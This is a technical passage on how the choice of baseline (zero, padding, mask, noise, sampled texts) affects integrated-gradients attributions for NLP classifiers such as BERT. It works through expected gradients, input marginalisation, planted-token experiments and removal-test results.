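### Noise, random tokens and whole texts

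Image researchers often use random noise as a baseline, drawing each pixel uniformly from the range of valid values. Embeddings have no such range, so the analyst has to choose one. Suppose every embedding coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, with extreme values of ±10. Noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 has a standard deviation of 5.8 in each coordinate, so the noise vector is almost six times as long as a typical word's embedding and remains the larger part of their mixture until $\alpha$ reaches 0.85.

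A random vector is nearly the same distance from every word embedding, which is the property Enguehard wants from the mask token. In 768 dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to every embedding, so if all the vectors have the same length, its distances to most words differ by only about 2%. But equal distances do not make the model's output neutral, and no text produces such a vector.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also tries Gaussian noise centred on the input, $x' = x + \varepsilon$. This is a poor representation of absence because the baseline is a noisy copy of the input. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, coordinate $i$ scores $-\varepsilon_i w_i$, which averages to zero over many draws however large $w_i$ is. In a curved model with noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the average is about

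$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2},$$

which measures how sharply the output bends at the input.

A baseline of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary has the embedding of an actual token at every position. If all tokens are equally likely, most of those drawn are rare words and word pieces. Weighting tokens by frequency produces mostly common words and punctuation, still in random order. Of these baselines, only a whole text sampled from a dataset is also grammatical.

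| Construction | Vector at each position | Could the model receive it as a text? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary mean | The same average, with equal weights | No |
| Frequency-weighted mean | The same average, mostly of common words | No |
| Uniform noise | A different random vector | No |
| Random tokens | A real token, drawn independently | Yes, as a jumble of words |
| Sampled text | A real token, in its original order | Yes |

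The phrase "uniform embedding" can mean one vector repeated at every position, an average with equal weights, noise from a uniform distribution, or tokens drawn with equal probability. Tan uses "uniform" in a single paper both for a baseline with the same value at every pixel and for random noise. A report has to state how the baseline was constructed for anyone to reproduce it.

### Expected gradients

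A random baseline gives different scores on each draw. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average the scores over the whole distribution $D$ from which the baselines come. Their method, expected gradients, defines the attribution of coordinate $i$ as

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\!\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

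where $U(0,1)$ means that $\alpha$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To estimate it, a program draws a baseline and a value of $\alpha$, computes the gradient at that one point, and multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. It repeats this $k$ times and averages:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(x_i - x'^{(j)}_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{(j)} + \alpha^{(j)}(x-x'^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

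The total follows from ordinary completeness. For any fixed baseline $x'$, averaging over $\alpha$ gives $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$, and these attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[F(x) - F(x')\big] = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The attributions therefore explain how the output at the text differs from the mean baseline output.

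An estimate from a finite sample approximates this total, but it can be noisy. Suppose the two-token model $f = x_1x_2$ is evaluated at $(2,1)$, and the baseline is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ with equal probability. Token 1 has an expected score of 0.5, but a single draw can give anything from −3 to 3, with a standard deviation of 1.32. The standard error is 0.13 after 100 draws, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 700 draws.

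It is natural to ask whether those 700 gradients would do more good if we followed fewer paths more closely. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the exact scores between baselines, and $V_w$ the average variance along a path. With $B$ gradients in all and $m$ random points on each path, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{m\,V_b + V_w}{B}.$$

For a fixed total number of points, the standard error is smallest at $m = 1$. In the example, $V_b$ is 0.25 and $V_w$ is 1.5, so 14 baselines with 50 points each give a standard error of 0.14, almost three times that of 700 baselines with one point each. Evenly spaced points can nearly remove $V_w$, but not $V_b$.

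Completeness is a weaker check with sampled baselines than with a fixed one. If we compute the integral exactly along each of 14 paths, the averaged scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output of the 14 baselines. This holds even if all 14 happen to be unusual texts, so the check can't detect an unrepresentative sample.

Erion and colleagues needed an estimate that took little compute because they used attributions during training, for example to penalise an image classifier when neighbouring pixels had very different scores. One draw per example was enough, since the errors averaged out over many training steps. An analyst explaining a single text has no later steps to average over. Erion and colleagues used 100 draws when they displayed the attributions of an image classifier that was already trained.

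Expected gradients also did better than ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 tests with artificial tables of correlated features, but the margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The tests replaced removed features with averages, resampled values or imputed values. Expected gradients represents missing information in a similar way, so the tests may have favoured it.

Captum offers this kind of estimate under the name GradientSHAP. In the study of BERTAgent, it took 0.047 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.454 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps. If it is faster because it takes a tenth as many gradients, the standard error is about three times as large as it would otherwise be. If the analyst supplies only one baseline, the method reduces to integrated gradients with randomly placed steps.

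The name refers to Shapley values, but integrated gradients can give different results. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, neither feature has an effect alone, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, because the squared feature has a steeper gradient along the path. Averaging over baselines does not remove this difference.

### Averaging scores and averaging baselines

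Expected gradients averages the attributions. It is easy to confuse this with averaging the baselines first and then computing one set of attributions.

| Procedure for $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$ | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two sets of scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scores from the average baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

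The model's output is 1 at both baselines but 0 at their average, so the totals have to differ. To see when this happens, we can expand token 1's score for a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$:

$$s_1 = \frac{(2-b_1)(1+b_2)}{2} = \frac{2 + 2b_2 - b_1 - b_1b_2}{2}.$$

Averaging the scores differs from using the average baseline only in that the term $\mathbb{E}[b_1b_2]$ replaces $\mathbb{E}[b_1]\,\mathbb{E}[b_2]$. The averaged score is therefore lower by half the covariance of $b_1$ and $b_2$ for both tokens. Here the covariance is 1, which accounts for the difference of 0.5.

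If we draw the two positions independently, the covariance is zero and the procedures agree in this model. They also agree in any linear model. In whole texts, neighbouring words such as "San" and "Francisco" depend on each other, so the procedures will usually give different results for a model that combines such words. A transformer also combines the coordinates of each embedding nonlinearly, so the procedures would generally disagree even if the tokens were independent.

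The literature uses similar terms for averaging inputs and averaging attributions, which makes the two easy to confuse. Tan lists "average over datasets" as a kind of baseline and shows an average training image. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "averaged baseline", but its formula averages the attributions.

### What averaging repairs and what it leaves open

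Averaging reduces baseline blindness when the baselines vary. With a baseline of $(1,1)$, token 2 scored zero because it matched the baseline, but its average score across baselines is 0.5. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus and we draw random tokens by frequency, about one draw in twenty will match a "the" in the text and give it a score of zero, but the other draws can still give it a nonzero score. Blindness remains wherever every baseline has the same token as the input. All of BERT's inputs begin with the start token, so that token scores zero no matter how many sampled texts we use as baselines.

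Averaging also makes the result depend less on a single unlucky draw. But the analyst still has to choose a distribution to sample from, so *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether sampling has merely "postponed the problem".

Baselines can usefully be sampled from different distributions, but the choice changes the sum of the attributions. Suppose a toxicity classifier outputs 0.98 for toxic comments and 0.02 for the rest. If 9.7% of the sampled comments are toxic, as in the Wikipedia data that Liu and Avci used, the mean baseline output is 0.11. If half are toxic, it is 0.50. The attributions for a comment with an output of 0.9 then sum to 0.79 or 0.40, respectively. If we sample only harmless comments, the attributions sum to 0.88 and show how this comment differs from harmless ones.

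Bardhan and colleagues compared two ways of averaging attributions over sampled baselines, using a particle physics classifier. The classifier separated simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary background collision. They sampled about 20 background events of each kind, roughly 200 baselines in all, and weighted the attributions either equally or in proportion to how often each kind occurs. They then retrained the classifier on only the highest-ranked features. With fewer than about 15 features, it performed better using the rankings from either average than using those from an all-zero baseline. The difference between the two averages was small.

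The rankings still differed. With equal weights, the top five features included the invariant masses of the reconstructed jets, although these masses do little to separate the two classes. They ranked much lower with realistic weights. Classifiers that use different sets of features can be almost equally accurate, so similar accuracy after retraining doesn't show that two baselines give the same explanation.

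An average can also hide effects of opposite sign. In the toy film classifier, "decent" scores +5 against "awful" and −2 against "superb". If two-sevenths of the baseline words are "awful" and the rest are "superb", the average score for "decent" is zero. A word that the model ignores could also average zero. The individual scores are worth keeping because their spread distinguishes the two cases.

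### Zero, padding and mask together

Some analysts run integrated gradients with a few familiar baselines, such as zero, padding and mask, instead of sampling. Averaging the results preserves completeness, because the averaged scores sum to $F(x)$ minus the average of the three baseline outputs. But these baselines are not a random sample, so dividing the standard deviation of the scores by $\sqrt3$ doesn't give a meaningful standard error. The average also depends on which baselines the analyst chose.

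In the two-token model, the baselines $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ give token 1 scores of 1, 1 and 0, and token 2 scores of 1, 0 and 1. Both tokens average 2/3, although $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ rank them in opposite orders. Adding the baseline $(0,1)$, which gives scores of 2 and 0, changes the averages to 1 and 0.5, so token 1 now ranks first even though the model is the same.

The separate results for each baseline are more informative than their average. If a word ranks first with every baseline, that finding does not depend on the choice among those baselines. If the sign of a word's attribution changes between baselines, the analyst should name the baseline when reporting the word as evidence for or against the prediction.

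Some of the spread may come only from different totals. Suppose a 100-token text has an output of 3 and one token is responsible for a tenth of the total. Given the mask and padding outputs in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, that token scores 0.29 with masks and 0.19 with padding. Its share is the same, and the difference in raw scores is not evidence about its rank. Shares are useful only when the total is well away from zero, because dividing by a total near zero produces huge numbers.

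Agreement between baselines can also be misleading. In a classifier trained from scratch, padding may have an all-zero embedding, which makes the zero and padding results identical. All the baselines may also keep the input's start and end markers, in which case those markers get zero attribution from every baseline. If the integration steps from a zero baseline miss a steep rise in the model's output, that baseline adds numerical error to the average. The analyst should check the approximation error for each baseline separately, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average.

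### Sampling whole texts

Images in a dataset usually have the same dimensions, so we can subtract one from another, but texts have different lengths. To use a 12-token review as the baseline for a 20-token one, we have to add eight tokens, usually padding, which brings back the problems of placeholder tokens. Cutting a longer review to 20 tokens can end it mid-sentence. Drawing only reviews of exactly 20 tokens avoids both problems, but it may leave few reviews to draw from. It also changes what the scores explain, since the text is compared only with others of its length.

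Even when the input and baseline have equal lengths, the subtraction pairs their words by position. "Honestly the film was not good" and "The film was not good honestly" have the same six words, and a sentiment classifier should give them almost the same output, so the attributions should sum to nearly zero. But every position has a different word, so "not" is compared with "good", and "good" with "honestly". Individual tokens can therefore have large positive and negative scores that result from the one-place shift.

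The points between the two sentences don't correspond to grammatical text either. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the embedding in the fifth position is the average of those for "not" and "good". If two embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles, their midpoint is equally close to both and 71% as long as either. Liu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients can work well when the path stays close to the model's training data, but performs poorly on large language models. A sampled text starts the path within that data and avoids the tiny vectors near zero, but the points between the sample and the input are mixtures of two texts.

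Computing time limits how far more sampling can help. BERTAgent took about 1.5 milliseconds per step on short tweets, so 100 baselines with 50 steps each would take 7.6 seconds per tweet. Taking one random point per baseline is much faster but requires enough draws to control the noise.

The baseline doesn't have to align with the input token by token if the method replaces pieces of text without following a path. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes an interface for such methods, in which the analyst supplies one replacement, a list of replacements or a function that samples them. In its example, a template describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, FL, and the baseline describes Sarah, a doctor in Seattle, WA. "Seattle" can replace "Palm Coast" even if the two have different numbers of tokens.

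The paper recommends replacements that fit the context and stay within the natural distribution of the data. Sampling the city and the state independently can produce "Seattle, FL", and the model's response to that mismatch then becomes part of the score. Drawing both from the same record prevents this.

### Filling gaps with a language model

A language model can supply replacements that suit a particular sentence. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, mask one token at a time and ask BERT how likely each vocabulary entry is in the gap. They run the classifier on the sentence with each candidate $v$ and average its outputs:

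$$\bar p_i = \sum_{v\in V} p_{\text{BERT}}(v \mid x_{-i})\;p(y \mid x_{-i}, v),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$ and $y$ is the class to explain. The token's score is the log-odds of the original prediction minus the log-odds of $\bar p_i$.

In one example, the classifier rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 in base-2 log-odds, which seems large for a comma. Among BERT's suggested replacements, "not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives it a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by just 0.001.

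Kim and colleagues' method is closely related to expected gradients. If a baseline differs from the text only at position $i$, the exact attribution of that token is $F(x) - F(x')$. Averaging over BERT's candidates gives $F(x)$ minus the weighted average output. If $F$ is the class probability, their score differs from this only in its conversion to log-odds. Their method runs complete sentences through the classifier, without gradients or inputs partway between two words. But each score comes from a separate change to the sentence, so the scores don't add up to a total for the whole text.

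Kim and colleagues also compared equal weights for all 30,522 entries with weights from word frequencies, ordinary BERT, and BERT further trained on film reviews. They judged the explanations misleading with equal or frequency weights and most reasonable with the further-trained BERT. Their judgement rests on a few examples and their expectation that words like "film" should not matter much. Whether or not that expectation is right, the weights affect the scores. With the same classifier, changing from ordinary to further-trained BERT reduced the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

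The formula suggests why. Let $q$ be the likelihood of the original word and $\bar F$ the average output with the other candidates. Then

$$F(x) - \big(qF(x) + (1-q)\bar F\big) = (1-q)\big(F(x) - \bar F\big).$$

A model trained on film reviews probably assigns a higher probability to "film", so $q$ rises and the score falls, whether or not the classifier uses the word.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) make this their main objection in *Double Trouble*. BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone", so only about 2% of any effect on the probability remains. The word's score stayed near zero even when they randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer.

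Pham and colleagues also question the evidence that input marginalisation beats simpler methods. Kim and colleagues had evaluated it with a test that replaces high-scoring tokens with BERT's suggestions, so the method and the test used the same model. On film reviews, Pham and colleagues reproduced its advantage in that test over replacing tokens with padding or the unknown token. It also beat plain deletion, which they added to the comparison, by 0.492 to 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted the tokens instead, input marginalisation did worse than plain deletion, 0.473 against 0.424. They found no evidence that it was better in tests based on retraining, human annotations or randomised weights.

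Another method, LIME, scores words by removing many at a time. Filling the gaps with BERT's replacements did improve LIME's results in the retraining tests, but not its agreement with human annotations. Realistic replacements may therefore matter more when much of the text changes at once, as it does in integrated gradients.

Running the classifier on every candidate is slow, so Kim and colleagues measured how many they could leave out. The table gives the correlation between the scores from fewer candidates and the scores from all 30,522.

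| Candidates included | Average number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Likelihood above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Likelihood above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 |

Choosing candidates by a likelihood threshold, which kept 33 on average, did better than always using 100, because the threshold includes more candidates where the gap is hard to predict. Pham and colleagues reached the same conclusions with ten candidates as with the longer list. On film reviews, those ten accounted for 81% of the probability on average.

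We can't infer from these numbers how many whole texts to sample for expected gradients, because a few words can cover most of the possibilities for one gap, but ten reviews can't cover most of the possible reviews. No published experiment on text seems to vary the number of sampled baselines in a comparable way. The BERTAgent study varied the number of path steps but not of sampled baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples for its images and left the comparison of sample sizes to future work.

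An analyst can still measure the noise for a particular text by splitting the draws in half and comparing the token rankings from each half. If the top tokens differ, the sample is too small to rank them.

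## How much the choice changes the result

For most sentences, nobody knows which words a classifier relied on, so when two baselines produce different word rankings, reading the sentence won't show which ranking is better. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model on texts in which they have planted the words that decide the label. Others use a removal test, in which they delete or replace the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes. The choice of baseline has had large effects in both kinds of experiment, but the best baseline has differed from one experiment to another.

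### Words planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and tied them to the labels. They sampled real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, set each label to match, and added the altered texts to the training set, which grew by 20%. A model can classify the altered texts correctly from the invented tokens alone.

They then checked that the models used the planted tokens. On test sets in which every text contained planted tokens, the BERT models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts helps predict the label, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens first.

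The planted tokens followed one of three rules, which the paper calls shortcuts. In the single-token shortcut, one token determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, that token determines the label only if another special token also occurs in the text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. Bastings and colleagues applied each rule to three datasets, which makes nine pairs of rule and dataset. SST2 contains film-review sentences of about 20 tokens each, IMDB contains whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments.

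Their main measure is precision. If a text contains two planted tokens, precision is the share of the two highest-scoring tokens that were planted. The table gives the results for BERT when the logit is the output being explained. The last column shows the precision when tokens are ranked by the length of the gradient at the actual text, which requires no baseline.

| Dataset and shortcut | Zero | Padding | Mask | Gradient length |
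|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
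| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The mask is the best of the three baselines, or ties for best, in eight rows. Its average precision is 0.65, compared with 0.44 for zero and 0.36 for padding. Padding scores highest in the first row, so someone who had tested only single tokens on SST2 would have recommended it. In the third row, its score is close to that of a random ranking, about 0.10.

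The gradient length, which takes a single gradient and no baseline, beat every baseline in every row but one, where it tied with the mask. For finding a planted word in a BERT classifier, integrated gradients with the best baseline never beat it, whether they used a hundred gradients along the path or a thousand. But gradient length is a more limited measure, since it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction, and the lengths don't add up to a change in output.

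Precision doesn't show how badly some of the rankings fail. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the list one has to go to find all the planted tokens. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, the gradient length needs 2 places, which is the minimum, while the mask baseline needs 110, zero 213 and padding 243. A random order needed 161 places in the version of this test for another network. The zero and padding baselines therefore seem to do worse than chance, even though they often put one of the two tokens near the top. A token with a score near zero would land near the middle, so the other planted token must often have had a negative score.

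A baseline can give a negative score even to a token that the output requires. In the two-token model $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$, the baseline $(0,-2)$ gives token 1 a score of −1 and token 2 a score of 3, although setting either token to zero would reduce the output to zero.

### Logits or probabilities

The mask baseline's lead over the zero baseline depends on the output being explained. When Bastings and colleagues explained the probability instead of the logit, with 100 steps, the mask baseline's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.43, and it did worse than the zero baseline in six of the nine pairs. For single tokens on Toxicity, its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.27.

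The chain rule suggests a reason. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier computes from the logit $z$, then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.0009 when the logit is 7. An attribution for the probability therefore comes almost entirely from the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5. If the path runs from a row of masks to a text with a confident prediction, that part may be a short stretch of blended embeddings.

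This would also explain the one setting in which the number of steps mattered, since a short stretch needs closely spaced steps. With the mask baseline and probabilities, going from 100 to 1,000 steps raised precision on the token-in-context shortcut from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

The zero baseline gave the same precision for logits and probabilities in all nine pairs, and gradient times input gave the same figures. We would expect this if normalisation had made the output flat along the path from zero. The factor $p(1-p)$ would then be equal at every step and could not change the ranking. The agreement between logits and probabilities is better evidence for a flat path than the match with gradient times input alone, because there is no obvious reason for the factor to cancel if the output changes along the path.

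### How often the top word changes

These experiments compare each baseline's results with the planted tokens, not with the results of other baselines. For single-token shortcuts, however, the precision figures give a minimum for how often two baselines disagree. Padding ranked the planted token first in 79% of the SST2 texts and zero did so in 29%, so in at least half of the texts padding ranked the planted token first and zero ranked another token first. Any two baselines with precisions $P_A$ and $P_B$ must differ on the top token in at least a share $|P_A - P_B|$ of the texts.

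| Baselines compared, BERT with logits | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and padding | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Zero and mask | 42% | 40% | 28% |
| Padding and mask | 8% | 71% | 33% |

The true rates may be much higher, since two baselines can both miss the planted token and rank different words first. The lower bound of 5% is therefore not very informative, but the lower bound of 71% means that an analyst who replaced padding with masks would have seen a different top word in most of the IMDB reviews. By the same calculation, changing the output from logits to probabilities, with the mask baseline on Toxicity, changed the top token in at least 42% of the comments.

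The other network in the experiment was an LSTM, which processes a text word by word. The choice of baseline hardly mattered for single tokens in this network. Zero, padding and the unknown token all had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00 with logits, so they agreed on the top word in about 98% of texts or more. Over all nine pairs, the averages were 0.88 for zero, 0.84 for the unknown token and 0.82 for padding.

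The differences that did appear favoured zero. On the two-token shortcuts in Toxicity, zero scored 0.95 both times, while the other two baselines scored between 0.67 and 0.78. The gradient length, which did so well on BERT, found only about half of the planted tokens in the two-token tests. The LSTM's embeddings don't pass through a normalisation layer, so the path from zero was not flat, and the zero baseline's precision did change with the output, for example from 0.83 to 0.68 on the ordered pairs in SST2. A result about baselines for one type of network therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

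Each figure comes from one trained model and one run, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Unlike ordinary words, the invented tokens did not appear in pre-training, and each one always decides the label or helps to decide it. Words in real texts usually add a little evidence each, and we can't tell from this experiment how well a baseline ranks such words.

For BERT, the unknown token may be worth trying as a baseline. Bastings and colleagues used it in LIME, which removes many words at once, but did not run integrated gradients from it. In most settings it worked better than the mask. On the token-in-context shortcut in SST2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask. They suspect this is because fine-tuning includes unknown tokens but no masks.

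### What a removal test measures

Planting words requires training a new model, but removal tests work on existing models, and most comparisons of baselines use them. Sanyal and Ren used three measures, which later papers adopted. Let $T$ be the 20% of words with the highest scores and $p$ the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text $x$.

- Comprehensiveness is $p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T)$. A high value is good, because it means that deleting the top words took away much of the support for the prediction.
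- Sufficiency is $p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$. A low value is good, because it means that the top words were enough to keep the prediction.
- Log-odds is $\log p(x \text{ with } T \text{ replaced}) - \log p(x)$. A low value is good. Despite its name, this is a difference between two log-probabilities.

If deleting the top words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.45. If replacing them causes the same drop, the log-odds score is −0.64. Deleting words shortens the text, while replacing them requires a filler token, for which Sanyal and Ren used padding.

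### From padding to masks

Enguehard ran these tests on three models and three film-review datasets, once with a padding baseline and once with a mask baseline. On SST2 with DistilBERT, switching from padding to masks raised the comprehensiveness of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 and lowered its sufficiency from 0.273 to 0.151. Sufficiency also fell from 0.315 to 0.226 for RoBERTa and from 0.398 to 0.352 for BERT.

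The table gives comprehensiveness for all nine combinations, using both ordinary integrated gradients and Enguehard's sequential version, which moves one word at a time.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary, padding | Ordinary, mask | Sequential, padding | Sequential, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
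| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

The mask improved the ordinary method in all nine cases, by 0.19 on average, and the gain was largest on the long IMDB reviews. Sufficiency also improved in all nine, though only from 0.414 to 0.410 for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

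The sequential method's score changed by 0.035 on average. This makes sense because its starting point contains one placeholder among real words, whereas the ordinary method starts from a text made only of placeholders. Enguehard describes the sequential method as robust to the choice of token, which is fair for SST2, but there are exceptions on other datasets. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the sequential method scored 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with masks, and for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes the mask made its score worse. In both cases, the ordinary method did better than the sequential method when both used a mask baseline, and it took a small fraction of the computing time.

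GradientSHAP, which takes gradients at random points between the text and its baselines, also scored better with the mask as its baseline in all nine cases. On SST2 with DistilBERT, its comprehensiveness rose from 0.191 to 0.303. It scored below ordinary integrated gradients throughout. However, it apparently used a single placeholder here, so this isn't evidence against sampling baselines from a dataset.

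The GradientSHAP scores also varied a lot between papers. For BERT on IMDB with padding, Sanyal and Ren report a comprehensiveness of 0.190 and Enguehard reports 0.088. Random points may account for some of this difference, but gradient times input has no random component, and the two papers still report 0.168 and 0.092 for it with BERT on SST2. Small differences between tables from different papers are therefore not worth interpreting.

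### A better path or a better baseline

The choice of baseline can change which of two methods looks better. In all nine of Enguehard's comparisons of comprehensiveness, Sanyal and Ren's bent path beat the straight line when the baseline was padding tokens and lost to it when the baseline was mask tokens.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* proposes another path, which uses real words near evenly spaced points on the straight line. It reports better results than both earlier methods and attributes them to the even spacing, but it also changed the baseline from padding to masks. The paper states that Sanyal and Ren's method started from padding. It doesn't name the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients, but its three SST2 scores for each model match Sanyal and Ren's padding scores to three decimal places.

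We can use Enguehard's results to estimate the effect of the baseline separately. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2, with Enguehard's figures in the first two rows.

| Path | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Sanyal and Ren's bent path | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Evenly spaced words | – | 0.389 | – | 0.293 |

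Giving Sanyal and Ren's path a mask baseline produces nearly the same score as the evenly spaced path. For DistilBERT, the mask baseline accounts for almost all of the improvement. For BERT, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports a comprehensiveness of 0.293 for both its own method and Sanyal and Ren's, so there was no improvement to explain. The straight line from a mask, the simplest of these methods, has the highest comprehensiveness in the table. It also scores higher than the evenly spaced path in all four comparisons on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, although the IMDB samples differ.

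The other measures are less one-sided. On SST2 with BERT, the evenly spaced path has slightly better sufficiency than the straight line from a mask, 0.342 against 0.352. In a question-answering test that removes the top half of the tokens, the evenly spaced path scored 0.742 on comprehensiveness for the start of the answer, compared with 0.732 for ordinary integrated gradients. If the ordinary method used padding there as well, changing both the path and the baseline gained only 0.01. The large effect of the mask on film reviews may therefore be partly specific to sentiment classifiers.

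### Whether a test favours its own filler

Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores should be the same in Enguehard's padding and mask results. For BERT on SST2, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are almost identical in the two, at about 0.092 and 0.439, but its log-odds score changes from −0.454 to −0.263.

Most likely, Enguehard changed the filler in the log-odds test together with the baseline. If so, replacing the same words with padding lowered the probability by about 36% on a geometric average, while replacing them with masks lowered it by 23%. The other two measures delete the words, so the filler doesn't affect them. The effect of the filler varies by model. For BERT, masks lowered the probability less than padding on all three datasets, but for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes they lowered it more, with a score of −0.257 compared with −0.152 for padding.

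For DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, using the mask improved the log-odds score of ordinary integrated gradients by 0.116. It also improved the score of gradient times input by 0.105 without changing that method's ranking, so nearly all of the gain for integrated gradients could come from a harsher filler. For BERT on SST2, the score improved from −0.658 to −0.981 although the filler had become milder, so the better ranking must have more than made up for that.

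A test that replaces removed tokens with a filler token may also give higher scores to rankings from a baseline made of that same token. For example, suppose a test on the two-token model $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$ replaces one token with a filler value and records how much the output drops.

| Filler value | Drop from replacing token 1 | Drop from replacing token 2 | Baseline that ranks them in this order |
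|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 3 | 4 | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 0) |

Each baseline scores best on the test that replaces removed tokens with that baseline's own value. The baseline $(1,1)$ ranks token 1 first, which is correct if removing a token means replacing its value with 1 and wrong if it means replacing it with −1. The test and the attribution both depend on a choice of how to represent a missing word, and when both make the same choice, the test can't show that it was right. Pham and colleagues found the same problem in the evaluation of input marginalisation, where the method and the test both used BERT to fill gaps.

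This bias could have helped the mask in the log-odds test but not in the comprehensiveness test, which deletes words and so uses neither placeholder. The comprehensiveness gains are therefore the best evidence in Enguehard's study. They are also well above the unexplained variation. Comprehensiveness for gradient times input changed by at most about 0.01 between the two sets of results, while ordinary integrated gradients gained 0.11 to 0.35.

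Deleting a word shifts every later word to a new position and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. None of the baselines in these studies resembles this kind of change, so deletion is a fairer test of them, but the shortened sentence can still be unfamiliar to the model. For the log-odds measure, a fairer design would test each baseline with each filler. If the mask baseline also scored best with padding as the filler, a match between baseline and filler could not be the reason.

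### A model on which the mask did worst

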